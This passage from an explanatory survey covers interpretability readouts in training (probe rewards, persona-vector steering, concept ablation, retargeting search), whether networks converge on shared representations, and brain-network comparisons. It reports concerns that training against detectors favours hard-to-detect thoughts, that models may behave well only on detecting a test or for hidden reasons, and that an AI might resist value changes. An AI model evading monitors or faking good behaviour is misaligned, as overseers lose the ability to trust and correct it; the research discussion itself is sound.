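| More careful writing after the system inserted corrections into the text | 35 |
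| False claims that the model successfully corrected or retracted | 13 |

The original model had no reward training, but with the same monitoring and inserted corrections it achieved a reduction of roughly 31 percent, so the monitoring system accounts for much of the benefit.

Over the first 300 training steps, computing the reward with probes cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for a stronger language model with web search. The final reward was the probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, so the model couldn't earn a high reward with an unreadable or off-topic correction.

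The reward probes worked equally well when the researchers later ran them on the trained model's own activations. This suggests that 360 steps of training had not greatly disturbed the features the probes used. Prasad and colleagues attribute the success partly to the frozen copy, and they caution that stronger optimization might change the result.

### Training from several seeds

No published study appears to have repeated this reward or penalty training on networks pretrained from different seeds. Prasad and colleagues started from one pretrained Gemma model. Repeating their fine-tuning with new seeds would show how reliable the method is for that model, but every run would begin with the same feature directions.

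The closest evidence comes from *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which trained models to keep their internal states readable. After 1,500 further training steps, the original probes performed close to chance. Probes moved between seeds performed at chance in all six pairs. An affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested. Fitting the map required activations from both networks on the same inputs, but no labels. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

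The same paper identifies a risk in rewarding readability directly. Suppose a layer carries ten features and a readout can reconstruct six of them. Training the layer to resemble its reconstruction can shrink the other four. The readout then appears to describe the layer better, but only because the layer contains less. When this happened, new probes also lost accuracy, so the information had not just moved.

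### Changing activations during training

Researchers can also use a known direction to alter a model's activations during training, without putting a readout in the loss. Chen, Arditi and colleagues studied one example in 2025, preventative steering with persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between average activations with and without a character trait, such as sycophancy.

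Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Suppose some training data contain flattering answers, and the model could fit them best by moving 3 units along its sycophancy vector. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to produce that movement. If the software supplies the 3 units instead, fitting the data requires less change to the weights. When the engineer stops adding the vector after training, the model should return to its less sycophantic state.

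According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), the original researchers favored preventative steering because it preserved the model's abilities, but they did not test whether it affected refusals of harmful requests. It plausibly could, because other forms of steering can weaken safety behavior. A low sycophancy reading after training is therefore not enough to show that the method worked as intended.

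Concept ablation fine-tuning, also introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted direction from the activations during training. If v is that direction, with length 1, the software replaces h with

h − (h·v)v.

The model must then fit the data without using v. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind interpretability researcher who worked on the method, says the method seems to work somewhat. He attributes this to gradient descent's tendency to take the easiest route. If the model has an acceptable way to fit the data, the intervention only has to make the unwanted way harder than the acceptable one. If the model can't do well on the task without breaking the intervention, the intervention needs to be much more robust.

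Both methods depend on a direction found in a trained model. If that direction stops matching the trait as fine-tuning continues, they may add or remove the wrong thing.

### Attaching value to a learned concept

In 2023 Byrnes proposed locating a concept in a trained AI and making the AI value it directly. The proposal concerns a hypothetical AI that learns as Byrnes thinks the brain does, with separate systems for beliefs and desires. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes suggests thinking of desires, in simplified form, as a linear function of beliefs:

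V(h) = v·h.

Here h represents the AI's current thought or plan, and V, itself a readout, is how appealing that thought or plan is. Engineers would first let the AI learn about the world, then find the activations that represent human flourishing, perhaps by recording what becomes active when the AI watches a video of someone talking about it. They would then set v so that this pattern had a very high value, which would make plans involving human flourishing attractive to the AI. Like a probe, this method finds the concept after training, wherever it has formed.

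Byrnes raises several objections. The engineers might accidentally select the concept of a person saying "human flourishing". They would also have to act after the AI had learned the concept but before it could interfere with the change. Activities that help the AI promote flourishing could become valuable to it in themselves and eventually compete with flourishing. As the AI learned more, it might also meet situations in which the things people associate with flourishing no longer occur together.

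Honesty or sincere helpfulness would be harder to locate. An AI can learn about human flourishing by watching people, but to find the right activations for sincerity, engineers would need to observe the AI itself being sincere. This is difficult because an AI that was helpful for some hidden reason might behave the same way. In the later review *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes says the plan has severe problems that may not be solvable. He is especially concerned about continued learning and about creating a motivation system unlike that of any existing agent.

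Separating beliefs from desires might prevent one problem with training on a readout. In Byrnes's design, a reward can change v but can't directly change the beliefs that the readout examines. Byrnes compares this to compassion, which can respond to the belief that a distant friend is suffering. Rewards could still reinforce plans that the readout happens to misjudge, and Byrnes thinks straightforward use of such training on language models is almost certainly a bad idea. One commenter suggested using gradient routing to create a similar separation, but it is unclear whether a language model has separate weights for desires or could learn them without performing worse.

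John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, makes a related proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The proposal assumes that an advanced AI has concepts similar to ours and a general search process that can look for ways to reach many different goals. Engineers would find the desired concept and the search process, then make that concept the target of the search. Wentworth calls this "retargeting the search".

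Wentworth acknowledges that either assumption could fail. Engineers would probably have to set the target repeatedly during training, before an unwanted goal became established. They would also have to choose a good target. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, since giving one a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

In the discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that future systems would contain such a search process, because efficient systems rely on shortcuts that may suit only the goal they were trained for. Another commenter gave the example of a chess program, whose knowledge of winning positions would be of little use if someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not the goal. For instance, straight-line distance helps find a route between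 any two points in a maze. Shah came to accept that retargeting could work for one kind of system Wentworth described, but still expected real systems to be more specialized.

### Keeping some readouts out of training

The main reason not to train on a readout is to preserve it as an independent test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unwanted thoughts partly favors thoughts that are harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz later called training on such tools "the most forbidden technique". If a company uses its only honesty probe as a reward, a good score from that probe afterward is weak evidence that the model is honest.

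A commenter on Nanda's essay argued that AI companies will adopt any useful training method unless someone has already shown that it damages their ability to inspect models. The commenter thought companies should have to show that a separate detector still works before using such a method.

Nanda argues against a general ban. All training rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and internal features may capture things that outputs don't. For example, they might help distinguish a model that behaves well for the right reasons from one that behaves well because it has detected a test. Nanda also doubts that current lie detectors are reliable enough to justify protecting them above everything else. Different tools may fail separately, so damage to one probe would not necessarily make every other method useless.

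The two sides can partly agree on frozen readouts. Nanda expects that researchers could usually fit a new probe after training a model against a frozen one. Nanda is more concerned about frequent refitting, which pushes the model to become hard for any such probe to read. The 2026 harmfulness experiments give some support to both hopes and worries about refitting. New probes remained accurate overall, but some later layers became harder to monitor when researchers had fitted a probe from scratch after every update. Those runs lasted only 50 updates, far fewer than a large training run.

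Readouts left out of the objective may also stop working, as the toxicity experiment with the text classifier suggests. A held-out probe isn't fully independent if it was fitted to the same labeled examples as the probe used in training, because both may have learned the same accidental pattern.

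## Whether larger networks converge enough for a fixed readout

If networks became more alike as they grew larger and more capable, a developer might eventually be able to copy a readout's weights from one training run to another. Researchers have found some evidence of growing similarity, but their measures ignore rotation, so they can't show whether the networks share coordinates.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

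In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained with different goals and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are two kinds of shadow cast by the same events.

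"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" takes its main evidence from a comparison of vision models with language models. The vision models were given 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, and the language models were given the captions. For each picture and its caption, the paper measures how many of the ten nearest neighbors are the same in both models. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbors with the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were also more alike.

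The highest overlap between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbors by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and training favors simple solutions over complicated ones. They also worked out an idealized case, in which a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two observations occur together than chance would predict:

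PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If two words each appear in 1 percent of passages and appear together in 0.1 percent, they occur together ten times as often as independent words would, and their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3. With enough data, and under some mild conditions, the best activation vectors f(a) and f(b) satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c,

where c is a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, pictures and sentences have the same PMI values, so the vision and language models end up with the same dot products.

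Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to draw. This objection matters less for two networks trained from different seeds, because they receive the same kind of data.

### What complete convergence would leave open

The equation above constrains only dot products. If a set of activation vectors satisfies it, so does every rotated copy, because for any rotation R,

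(R f(a)) · (R f(b)) = f(a) · f(b).

Two networks could therefore both reach the ideal representation and still have honesty directions at right angles to each other. Neighbor overlap, CKA and the other measures in the dispute described below are also unchanged by rotation. (Some of the studies first clip very large activations, which can make their scores depend somewhat on the axes.) Even if two networks scored perfectly on all these measures, a developer could not assume that honesty has the same direction in both.

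Convergence would still make alignment maps easier to fit. If two layers of the same width had the same dot product for every pair of inputs, a single rotation would convert one network's activation vectors exactly into the other's, and an engineer could use it to transfer every probe between the networks. The full title of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* describes language and vision models as agreeing "approximately up to a rotation".

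Agreement on nearest neighbors is a much weaker condition and doesn't guarantee that such a rotation exists. Shi and colleagues show that two networks can rank all the distances between inputs in the same order and still have a CKA close to zero. The dispute over what converges therefore affects how simple an alignment map can be, but a fixed readout would fail however the dispute is resolved.

### Correcting similarity for chance

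*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of the apparent convergence is an artifact of model size. CKA is biased upward when layers are wide and inputs are few. Researchers also usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions many times and recalculated the highest score each time. They set a threshold τ that only about 5 percent of these chance scores exceeded, and rescaled the real score s as

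(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

with negative results set to 0. For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

Before this correction, a language model's CKA with vision models had a correlation of 0.86 with its ability. Afterward, that correlation fell to 0.45, while the one for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

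The problem that Shi and colleagues found with this correction, mentioned earlier in connection with universal neurons, comes from CKA's chance level. For a pair of layers, the average chance score is

√(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1),

where D_A and D_B are the numbers of dimensions that the two layers effectively use and n is the number of inputs. With 100 and 25 effective dimensions and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.05. The threshold for the highest score follows the largest of these chance levels, which may belong to a different pair of layers from the one with the highest real score. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the real score does, the correction can turn a rising trend into a falling one.

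The table shows the correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with vision models, for four families of language models.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, from the middle or end of the network, the trend had the same sign before and after correction in all four families. They conclude that convergence of the overall geometry remains an open question.

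Their results are also a reason for caution about neighbor overlap. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the correlation between overlap and model size was 0.84 when they prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, but −0.92 when they skipped the clipping and only scaled each vector to length 1. A trend that depends this much on a preparation step is weak support for a prediction about much larger networks, and the LLaMA and OpenLLaMA results each come from only three model sizes.

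### Larger test sets and finer distinctions

In a set of 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbors may not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore searched for neighbors in much larger collections. With millions of items to choose from, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the photograph's caption to one about the same make of car, so both matches would be sensible but would point to different items.

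For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbors for each item fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language was stable only when the number of neighbors was set to 1 percent of the collection, or 150,000 neighbors in a collection of 15 million, so the structure they share is coarse.

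Longer captions helped, but the benefit leveled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models did not continue the original trend when ability was measured with reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued on two tests of ordinary language prediction and common sense.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the change of scale, since the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer together. This explanation is compatible with the measurements of Koepke and colleagues, who also describe the larger collections as a finer test. That finer test is more relevant to someone who wants to move a monitor for a narrow concept between networks.

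### Spanning trees

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Separating these differences required a global measure that ignores exact distances.

From each model's activations, they built a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. They then counted the links that the two models' trees shared. After correction for chance, this overlap generally rose with model size, as neighbor overlap did. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968.

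The researchers then reduced the credit for a shared link if its length differed between the models. After adjusting for overall scale, a link with lengths ℓ_A and ℓ_B counted as

exp(−|log ℓ_A − log ℓ_B| / t),

where a smaller t is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the link counts as 0.91 when t is 1 and 0.39 when t is 0.1. At t = 0.1, the average tree score fell to about 35 percent of its original value and the neighbor score to 39 percent. The rise with model size also became weaker as t got smaller. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

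The conclusion about global structure is less secure. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 percent of those shared by vision and language models. The tree score therefore mostly reflects local structure, which helps explain why it agreed so closely with the local measure. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched better in larger models.

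### Networks that differ only in their seeds

Nearly all of this evidence compares vision models with language models. A fixed readout is more likely to work when a developer retrains the same design from a new seed, but far fewer studies vary only the seed.

According to the survey by Lu and colleagues, Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained from different random starting weights were more alike when they generalized better to new data, and Kornblith and colleagues found in 2019 that wider networks were more alike. But Brown and colleagues found that extra width barely improved the match between individual units.

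Language models trained from different seeds don't simply grow more alike as they learn. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the output probabilities of five PolyPythias runs at each of five sizes and found four phases:

1. For about 16 steps, the models give every token nearly the same probability, so they barely differ.
2. Until about step 256, they become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
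3. Until about step 2,000, they grow apart as they begin to use context, each in its own way.
4. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again.

The models' predictions improved throughout training, even while the models were diverging from one another. Their final predictions were most similar for common words and for grammatical words such as "the" and "of", and less similar for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, the predictions differed more than they had at the start.

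These differences are in the models' outputs rather than their internal geometry. Van der Wal and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations and describe training as largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Shi and colleagues tested finer distinctions by measuring neighbor overlap on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned pictures. The last column of the table shows how much of the overlap would remain over that range if it declined at the typical rate.

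| Pair of models | Typical change in overlap when the test set doubles (%) | Overlap remaining after a 64-fold increase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A vision model and a language model | −33 | 9 |
| Two vision models | −14 | 42 |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | −1 | 96 |
| Chance | −50 | 2 |

So the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found doesn't seem to apply to networks that differ only in their seeds. But an overlap that stays flat can still be low, and the Pythia result comes from just four pairs of models with 410 million weights.

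That is also the largest size in PolyPythias. The Gemma model that Prasad and colleagues trained to reduce false statements has about 30 times as many weights. Training a large language model several times is expensive, and no published study appears to have compared the internals of models with many billions of weights that differ only in their seeds. The larger models in the Platonic studies also differ in design and data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the seed.

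### Whether more data removes the effect of the seed

Shi and colleagues also studied a case simple enough to solve exactly, a linear network that compresses an input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. If training uses very small steps and no weight decay, the matrix

EEᵀ − WᵀW

keeps its starting value throughout. It measures the imbalance between the two sets of weights, and the imbalance determines how much the compressed layer stretches each direction. If the imbalance along a direction is λ, squared lengths in that direction are multiplied by

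(λ + √(λ² + 4)) / 2,

compared with a balanced network. One run with λ = 1.5 would double them, and another with λ = −1.5 would halve them. The starting weights thus have a permanent effect on the geometry, however much data the network receives.

In simulations without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs met the researchers' standard for agreement on neighbors, distances or CKA at any finite amount of data, and none of 500 pairs met it in the limit of infinite data. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably once they had at least 4,096 examples each. But weight decay still lets the runs differ by a rotation, as in the linear networks of Braun, Grant and Saxe.

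Image classifiers were less sensitive to the seed than this theory suggested. Shi and colleagues examined a layer of nine units just before the output. With 250,000 training images and weight decay, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on both neighbors and distances. Without weight decay, all 96 still agreed on neighbors, which they had not expected. The geometry of some layers in practical networks could therefore plausibly converge across seeds, but this depends on the training recipe as well as on size and data.

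Theorists have begun to treat shared geometry and shared coordinates separately. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Ziyin and Chuang that, in certain deep linear networks, the randomness of ordinary training favors solutions that match except for a rotation, even though most of the lowest-loss solutions don't match. They also describe how Doshi and colleagues used artificial languages with partly shared grammars to derive when representations share neighborhoods and when they share coordinates.

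### Natural latents

John Wentworth, who proposed retargeting an AI's search, expects advanced AI systems to share many human concepts because of how the world is structured, a view called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Distant parts of the world usually affect one another through a small amount of summary information, so any good predictor benefits from tracking it. For example, someone predicting how a container of gas will affect its surroundings needs to know the gas's temperature and pressure but not the position of every molecule.

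Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell made part of this idea precise with natural latents. A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: the latent can be worked out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone.

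Suppose two agents assign the same probabilities to the observations but explain them with different latents, A and B. If A satisfies mediation and B satisfies redundancy, then A determines B. By redundancy, B can be worked out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers must be equal. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once A is known, so the two answers are independent too. Independent answers can always be equal only if neither varies, so knowing A fixes B. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

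A bent coin comes close to meeting both conditions. Its bias explains everything that two long runs of tosses have in common, and either run is enough to estimate it. But one agent might store the bias as a probability of heads, such as 0.8, and another as odds, such as 4 to 1. Each number can be calculated from the other, but the conversion isn't linear, so even a rotation might not translate between the agents. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect that some map aligns the agents' representations, but not that they share coordinates.

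It also requires the agents to make at least approximately the same predictions, but Fehlauer and colleagues found that small language models with different seeds often don't. Each agent must also use a natural latent, which rules out a concept that only one piece of evidence can reveal. A person's general honesty may qualify, since many separate statements provide evidence of it, but it is less clear that a network's honesty in its current answer does.

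### Concepts people don't have

Others, including Yudkowsky, expect more capable systems to think in concepts that people don't use. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for a narrow purpose might find effective shortcuts that have little to do with a general model of reality. They also note that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, which could make today's models look more human than future ones will.

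Koepke and colleagues draw on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that each species lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists largely of temperature differences, and a bat's of echoes. Similarly, a system with different senses or goals might divide the world differently from people.

Both sides could be partly right, because networks might converge with one another without converging on human concepts. These studies can't rule that out, because their models learned mostly from pictures and text that people had made or chosen. If two capable networks shared a concept that matched honesty only in the cases people can label, a readout of that concept would be wrong in other cases in both networks, even if the alignment map between them were perfect.

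## Where the analogy with brains breaks down

Turner compared a developer who writes a reward before training with a genome that wires a brain before birth. Neither has information about where learning will put a concept. But brains and networks differ in why they vary, how they are laid out and when they can be inspected, and some of these differences make concepts easier to find in a brain than in a network.

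Many researchers who use the comparison have a more modest aim. Mehrer and colleagues want neuroscientists to treat networks like experimental participants. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) suggests using networks to model how people differ in their abilities and preferences. Researchers could change the seed to give each copy different starting weights, but they could also vary its experiences, number of units or goals, such as a stronger tendency to explore.

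### Causes of variation

Two networks can differ only in their seeds, but two people usually differ in their genes, their upbringing and their own experiences, as well as in chance events during development. Twin studies try to separate these causes. If r_MZ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and r_DZ is the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest version of the method estimates

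A = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ), C = 2r_DZ − r_MZ and E = 1 − r_MZ.

A is the share of the variation due to genes, C is the share due to the environment that twins have in common, and E is everything else. With correlations of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, A is 0.4, C is 0.1 and E is 0.5.

E combines each twin's own experiences with developmental chance. As Raghav, Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome*, it also includes measurement error, which is considerable in brain scans because head movement, scanner drift and changes in alertness all affect the results. If two scans of the same person correlate at only 0.7, then 0.3 of the 0.5 in the example is error or a temporary change in the person's state, and only 0.2 reflects lasting differences between twins.

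Estimates of how much genes contribute to differences between brains depend heavily on what researchers measure. *The heritability of multi-modal connectivity in human brain activity* used scans of 820 people and attributed about 15 percent of the variation in connections between brain regions to genes, and much less to the upbringing twins share. In *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity*, Gruskin, Vieira and colleagues (2026) analyzed existing scans of 178 people, nearly all twins, watching film clips. Genes explained about 37 percent of the variation in patterns of connections, but only about 7 percent of the variation in moment-to-moment activity.

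Identical twins' activity was still 59 percent more alike than that of unrelated people. These figures are compatible if unrelated people's responses correlate only weakly. If their correlation were 0.10, for instance, a 59 percent increase would bring it to only 0.16.

The closest biological equivalent of a network seed is chance during development, which twin studies can't separate from experience. In *What makes each of us unique?*, Leao, Duque and Dietrich (2024) review experiments in which genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions still differ in their nervous systems and behavior. In experiments on laboratory animals, 70 to 80 percent of the variation in body weight came from neither genes nor a common environment. Leao and colleagues caution that the role of chance in mammalian brains is still poorly understood.

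Researchers can separate the causes of individual differences more cleanly in networks than in brains, though the results don't give a single ranking. Mehrer and colleagues compared the effects of new training images and new starting weights, but they kept the seed fixed when they changed the images. Their comparison therefore doesn't show what happens when data and seed both change, as their equivalents do between people. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* did change both. When teacher and student had different starting weights and different training text, 37 percent of OLMo students outscored every control. The figure was also 37 percent when they shared only their starting weights, and 48 percent when they shared only the text. Those experiments measured how easily a preference passed between models, not where the models represented it.

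*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that data order may matter somewhat more than starting weights for how different kinds of text contribute to training. It relied on PolyPythia models released to isolate each factor, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the models meant to differ in starting weights had the same ones. If so, the comparison understates the effect of the weights.

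Seeds also seem to produce smaller lasting differences in ability than one might expect among people. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports on 60,000 fully trained image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The quarter that did best on half of the test images were only 0.02 percent better than average on the other half, so most of the apparent differences in skill were luck with particular images. The real differences were larger when training was short or the test images came from a different source.

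Genetic differences between people don't necessarily make a concept harder to locate, because a genome has to specify where the concept is only in the brain it builds. A gene that shifted the layout could in principle also shift the circuit that reads it. Sexual reproduction makes this coordination harder by mixing the relevant genes in every generation. Chance and individual experience are more serious obstacles because the genome contains no record of either. In this respect, concepts are harder to locate in a brain than in a network, since a developer can at least keep the training data the same.

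### Layout

Before training, nothing distinguishes one position in an ordinary network layer from another. The cortex, by contrast, inherits much of its large-scale organization. *Heritable functional architecture in human visual cortex* describes maps in which neighboring parts of the visual field correspond to neighboring groups of neurons. Genes and incoming nerve connections both influence how the cortex divides into regions. On a larger scale, *Heritability of functional gradients in the human subcortico-cortical connectivity* examined nearly 2,000 adults and children and found a heritable gradient in the connections between the cortex and deeper structures. The gradient runs from networks for sensation and movement to networks that combine many kinds of information.

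A genome can also specify connections by cell type, so a neuron can reach the right target even if its cell body is in a different place. In cloned grasshoppers, the cell bodies of certain neurons varied in position by several hundred micrometers, but the paths of their output fibers varied by only about 20. Genes determined whether a neuron connected to its target, but not how many connections it made.

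Cell types may be least useful for locating learned concepts. A 2023 study of the mouse brain, described in Asterisk, found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes assigns these areas mainly to the hardwired steering subsystem. The cortex, where he expects abstract concepts to form, has a more uniform structure.

Knowing only which region of the cortex a neuron is in also leaves many candidates. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so a region that made up 1/400 of it would contain about 40 million. Turner's example of people blind from birth suggests that the link between location and function depends on normal development.

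Gruskin and colleagues found evidence that genes influence the layout of brain function, meaning where processing happens, even within large regions. They used hyperalignment to remove differences in where people's brains processed a film while keeping differences in how they processed it. This lowered the heritability of brain activity by about a third, so some of the similarity between twins comes from a shared layout. Aligning the brains within patches of about 100 square millimeters lowered heritability by roughly 15 percent, according to the fitted curve for the first day. Using patches ten times larger only about doubled the reduction. The researchers conclude that genes control the layout most strongly at a fine scale.

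Genes therefore influence the fine layout of the brain as well as the coarse layout. But "fine" here refers to differences between points on a brain scan, each of which covers many thousands of neurons. Heritability also measures how much of the variation between people is due to genetic differences, not how precisely a genome specifies a location. Nearly everyone is born with two hands, so genes explain little of the variation in the number of hands, even though they direct the growth of both. Conversely, identical twins can have similar layouts even if different neurons represent a given concept in each twin.

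Layout makes concepts easier to locate in a brain than in an ordinary network. A genome can direct a learned predictor to take its inputs from a promising region, so the predictor has fewer inputs to search. A network's developer knows which layer to try but has to create any finer layout deliberately, for example by routing gradients to chosen units. Topographic training alone wouldn't be enough, because it fixes only the relative positions of features.

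### Access and timing

A developer can address a network's concepts more easily than a genome can address a brain's. The clearest reason is that the developer can wait until training ends, record every unit on thousands of labeled examples and fit a probe. The genome has to supply circuits and learning rules before the brain learns, and it can't revise them afterward to match the concepts a particular brain has learned.

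Evolution compensates to some extent by testing genomes over many generations, but it can only preserve what offspring inherit. Leao and colleagues, for example, describe a group of fruit fly visual neurons whose wiring varies by chance, with between 6 and 23 of them reaching one of their two target areas. The difference in this wiring between the left and right sides of a fly's brain affects how well the fly orients toward an object. When researchers bred from flies with extreme behavior, the offspring again showed the full range, because chance set the wiring anew in each fly.

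If the exact location of a learned concept varies in the same way, natural selection can't gradually produce a mechanism that relies on a fixed location. It could still favor a procedure that finds the concept wherever it forms, such as a predictor that learns from an innate teaching signal. A developer could similarly test one fitting procedure on many training runs, but this would be expensive for a large model.

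### Copying

A company can train a network once and run millions of identical copies. A probe fitted on one copy works on all of them and makes the same mistakes on each. Biological reproduction can copy a genome but not a trained brain. Nine-banded armadillos always give birth to genetically identical young, normally four that share a placenta, and Leao and colleagues propose studying them to measure how much chance contributes to differences between mammalian brains. Each of the four develops its own connections and learns its own concepts, so they resemble separate training runs more than copies of one trained network.

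For a developer, the seed matters again when a new model replaces the old one. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) followed one layer in networks that differed only in their seeds. The networks developed markedly different arrangements in that layer early in pretraining and kept them as training continued.

Retraining from a common pretrained model is less disruptive. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) fine-tuned image models to recognize birds. Two versions of the same pretrained model had an average concept similarity of about 0.89 after fine-tuning with different seeds, compared with about 0.80 for models with different kinds of pretraining. But Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning. Copying still makes networks much easier to work with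 than brains, because a developer has to find a concept only once per trained model, while researchers have to find it again in every brain.

### Learning with the circuits already in place

Innate circuits can influence which concepts a brain learns. The Asterisk essay describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how infants might learn about hands and gaze. A simple innate detector responds when one object makes another move, which the learning system uses to identify hands. An innate face detector draws attention to the eyes. The system can then learn to tell where someone is looking by assuming that people tend to look toward hands. The genome supplies a sequence of signals that helps the concept of gaze form, so it never has to locate the finished concept.

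Songbirds have an innate motivation that depends on learned information. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song, then practices it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond according to how closely each note matches the memorized song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The genome can't contain the particular song, but it can encode a system that learns one and uses it as a standard.

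This early influence makes a brain's concepts easier to address. Ordinary pretraining mainly trains a language model to predict the next token, and developers usually add readouts for particular concepts later. They could train a readout alongside the network from the start, but they would need a training signal that stayed accurate as the network changed. Continued learning can also disrupt a brain's readouts, because concepts can move after a circuit has learned to read them. A deployed network's weights usually stay fixed until someone updates them.

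Supporters of Byrnes's theory consider this the most useful part of the comparison. The Asterisk essay argues that AI researchers have paid too little attention to what training signals should teach, and that neuroscience could help. It also acknowledges that developers don't train language models this way, and says the theory would have little relevance to AI safety if such models can become generally intelligent without a brain-like design.

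### Measurement

Brain scans are noisy and pool the activity of many neurons, whereas a developer can take exact readings from a network. The imprecision of scans limits what researchers can learn about how a genome finds a concept, but it doesn't affect how easily the genome can find it.

The scale of measurement can greatly change an estimate of genetic influence. In the film study, the average heritability of brain activity was about 2 percent at single points on the cortex and about 7 percent when the researchers averaged those points into 400 regions. They also estimated the heritability of how long activity persists across the cortex, and got 38 percent on the first day and 75 percent on the second for the same people. They attribute the gap to their limited sample size.

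Some differences between brains remain after researchers account for layout. Haxby and colleagues found that hyperalignment made individual differences much smaller but more consistent across separate datasets. People's brains therefore seem to encode somewhat different information.

Exact recordings also leave some questions open. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, on each of several tasks, with 30 seeds per configuration. In one task, a network had to remember three values, each 1 or −1. Networks with different designs had noticeably different geometries, but they generally solved the task the same way, with eight stable states, one for each combination of values.

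Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that a trained network's geometry was sometimes closer to that of an untrained network with the same design than to that of a trained network with a different design. They therefore warn against inferring how a brain works from its geometric similarity to a network. Their result is also somewhat encouraging for the comparison between networks and brains, because two systems with different geometries may still perform the same computation.

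### What each field can take from the other

| Idea | Direction | What carries over | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning responses to the same inputs | Brains to networks | A way to convert readouts between finished systems | A way to set a readout's weights before learning |
| Innate signals that train learned predictors | Brains to networks | The idea of fixing the teaching signal and letting experience determine the connections | The innate signals themselves, which a developer would have to design |
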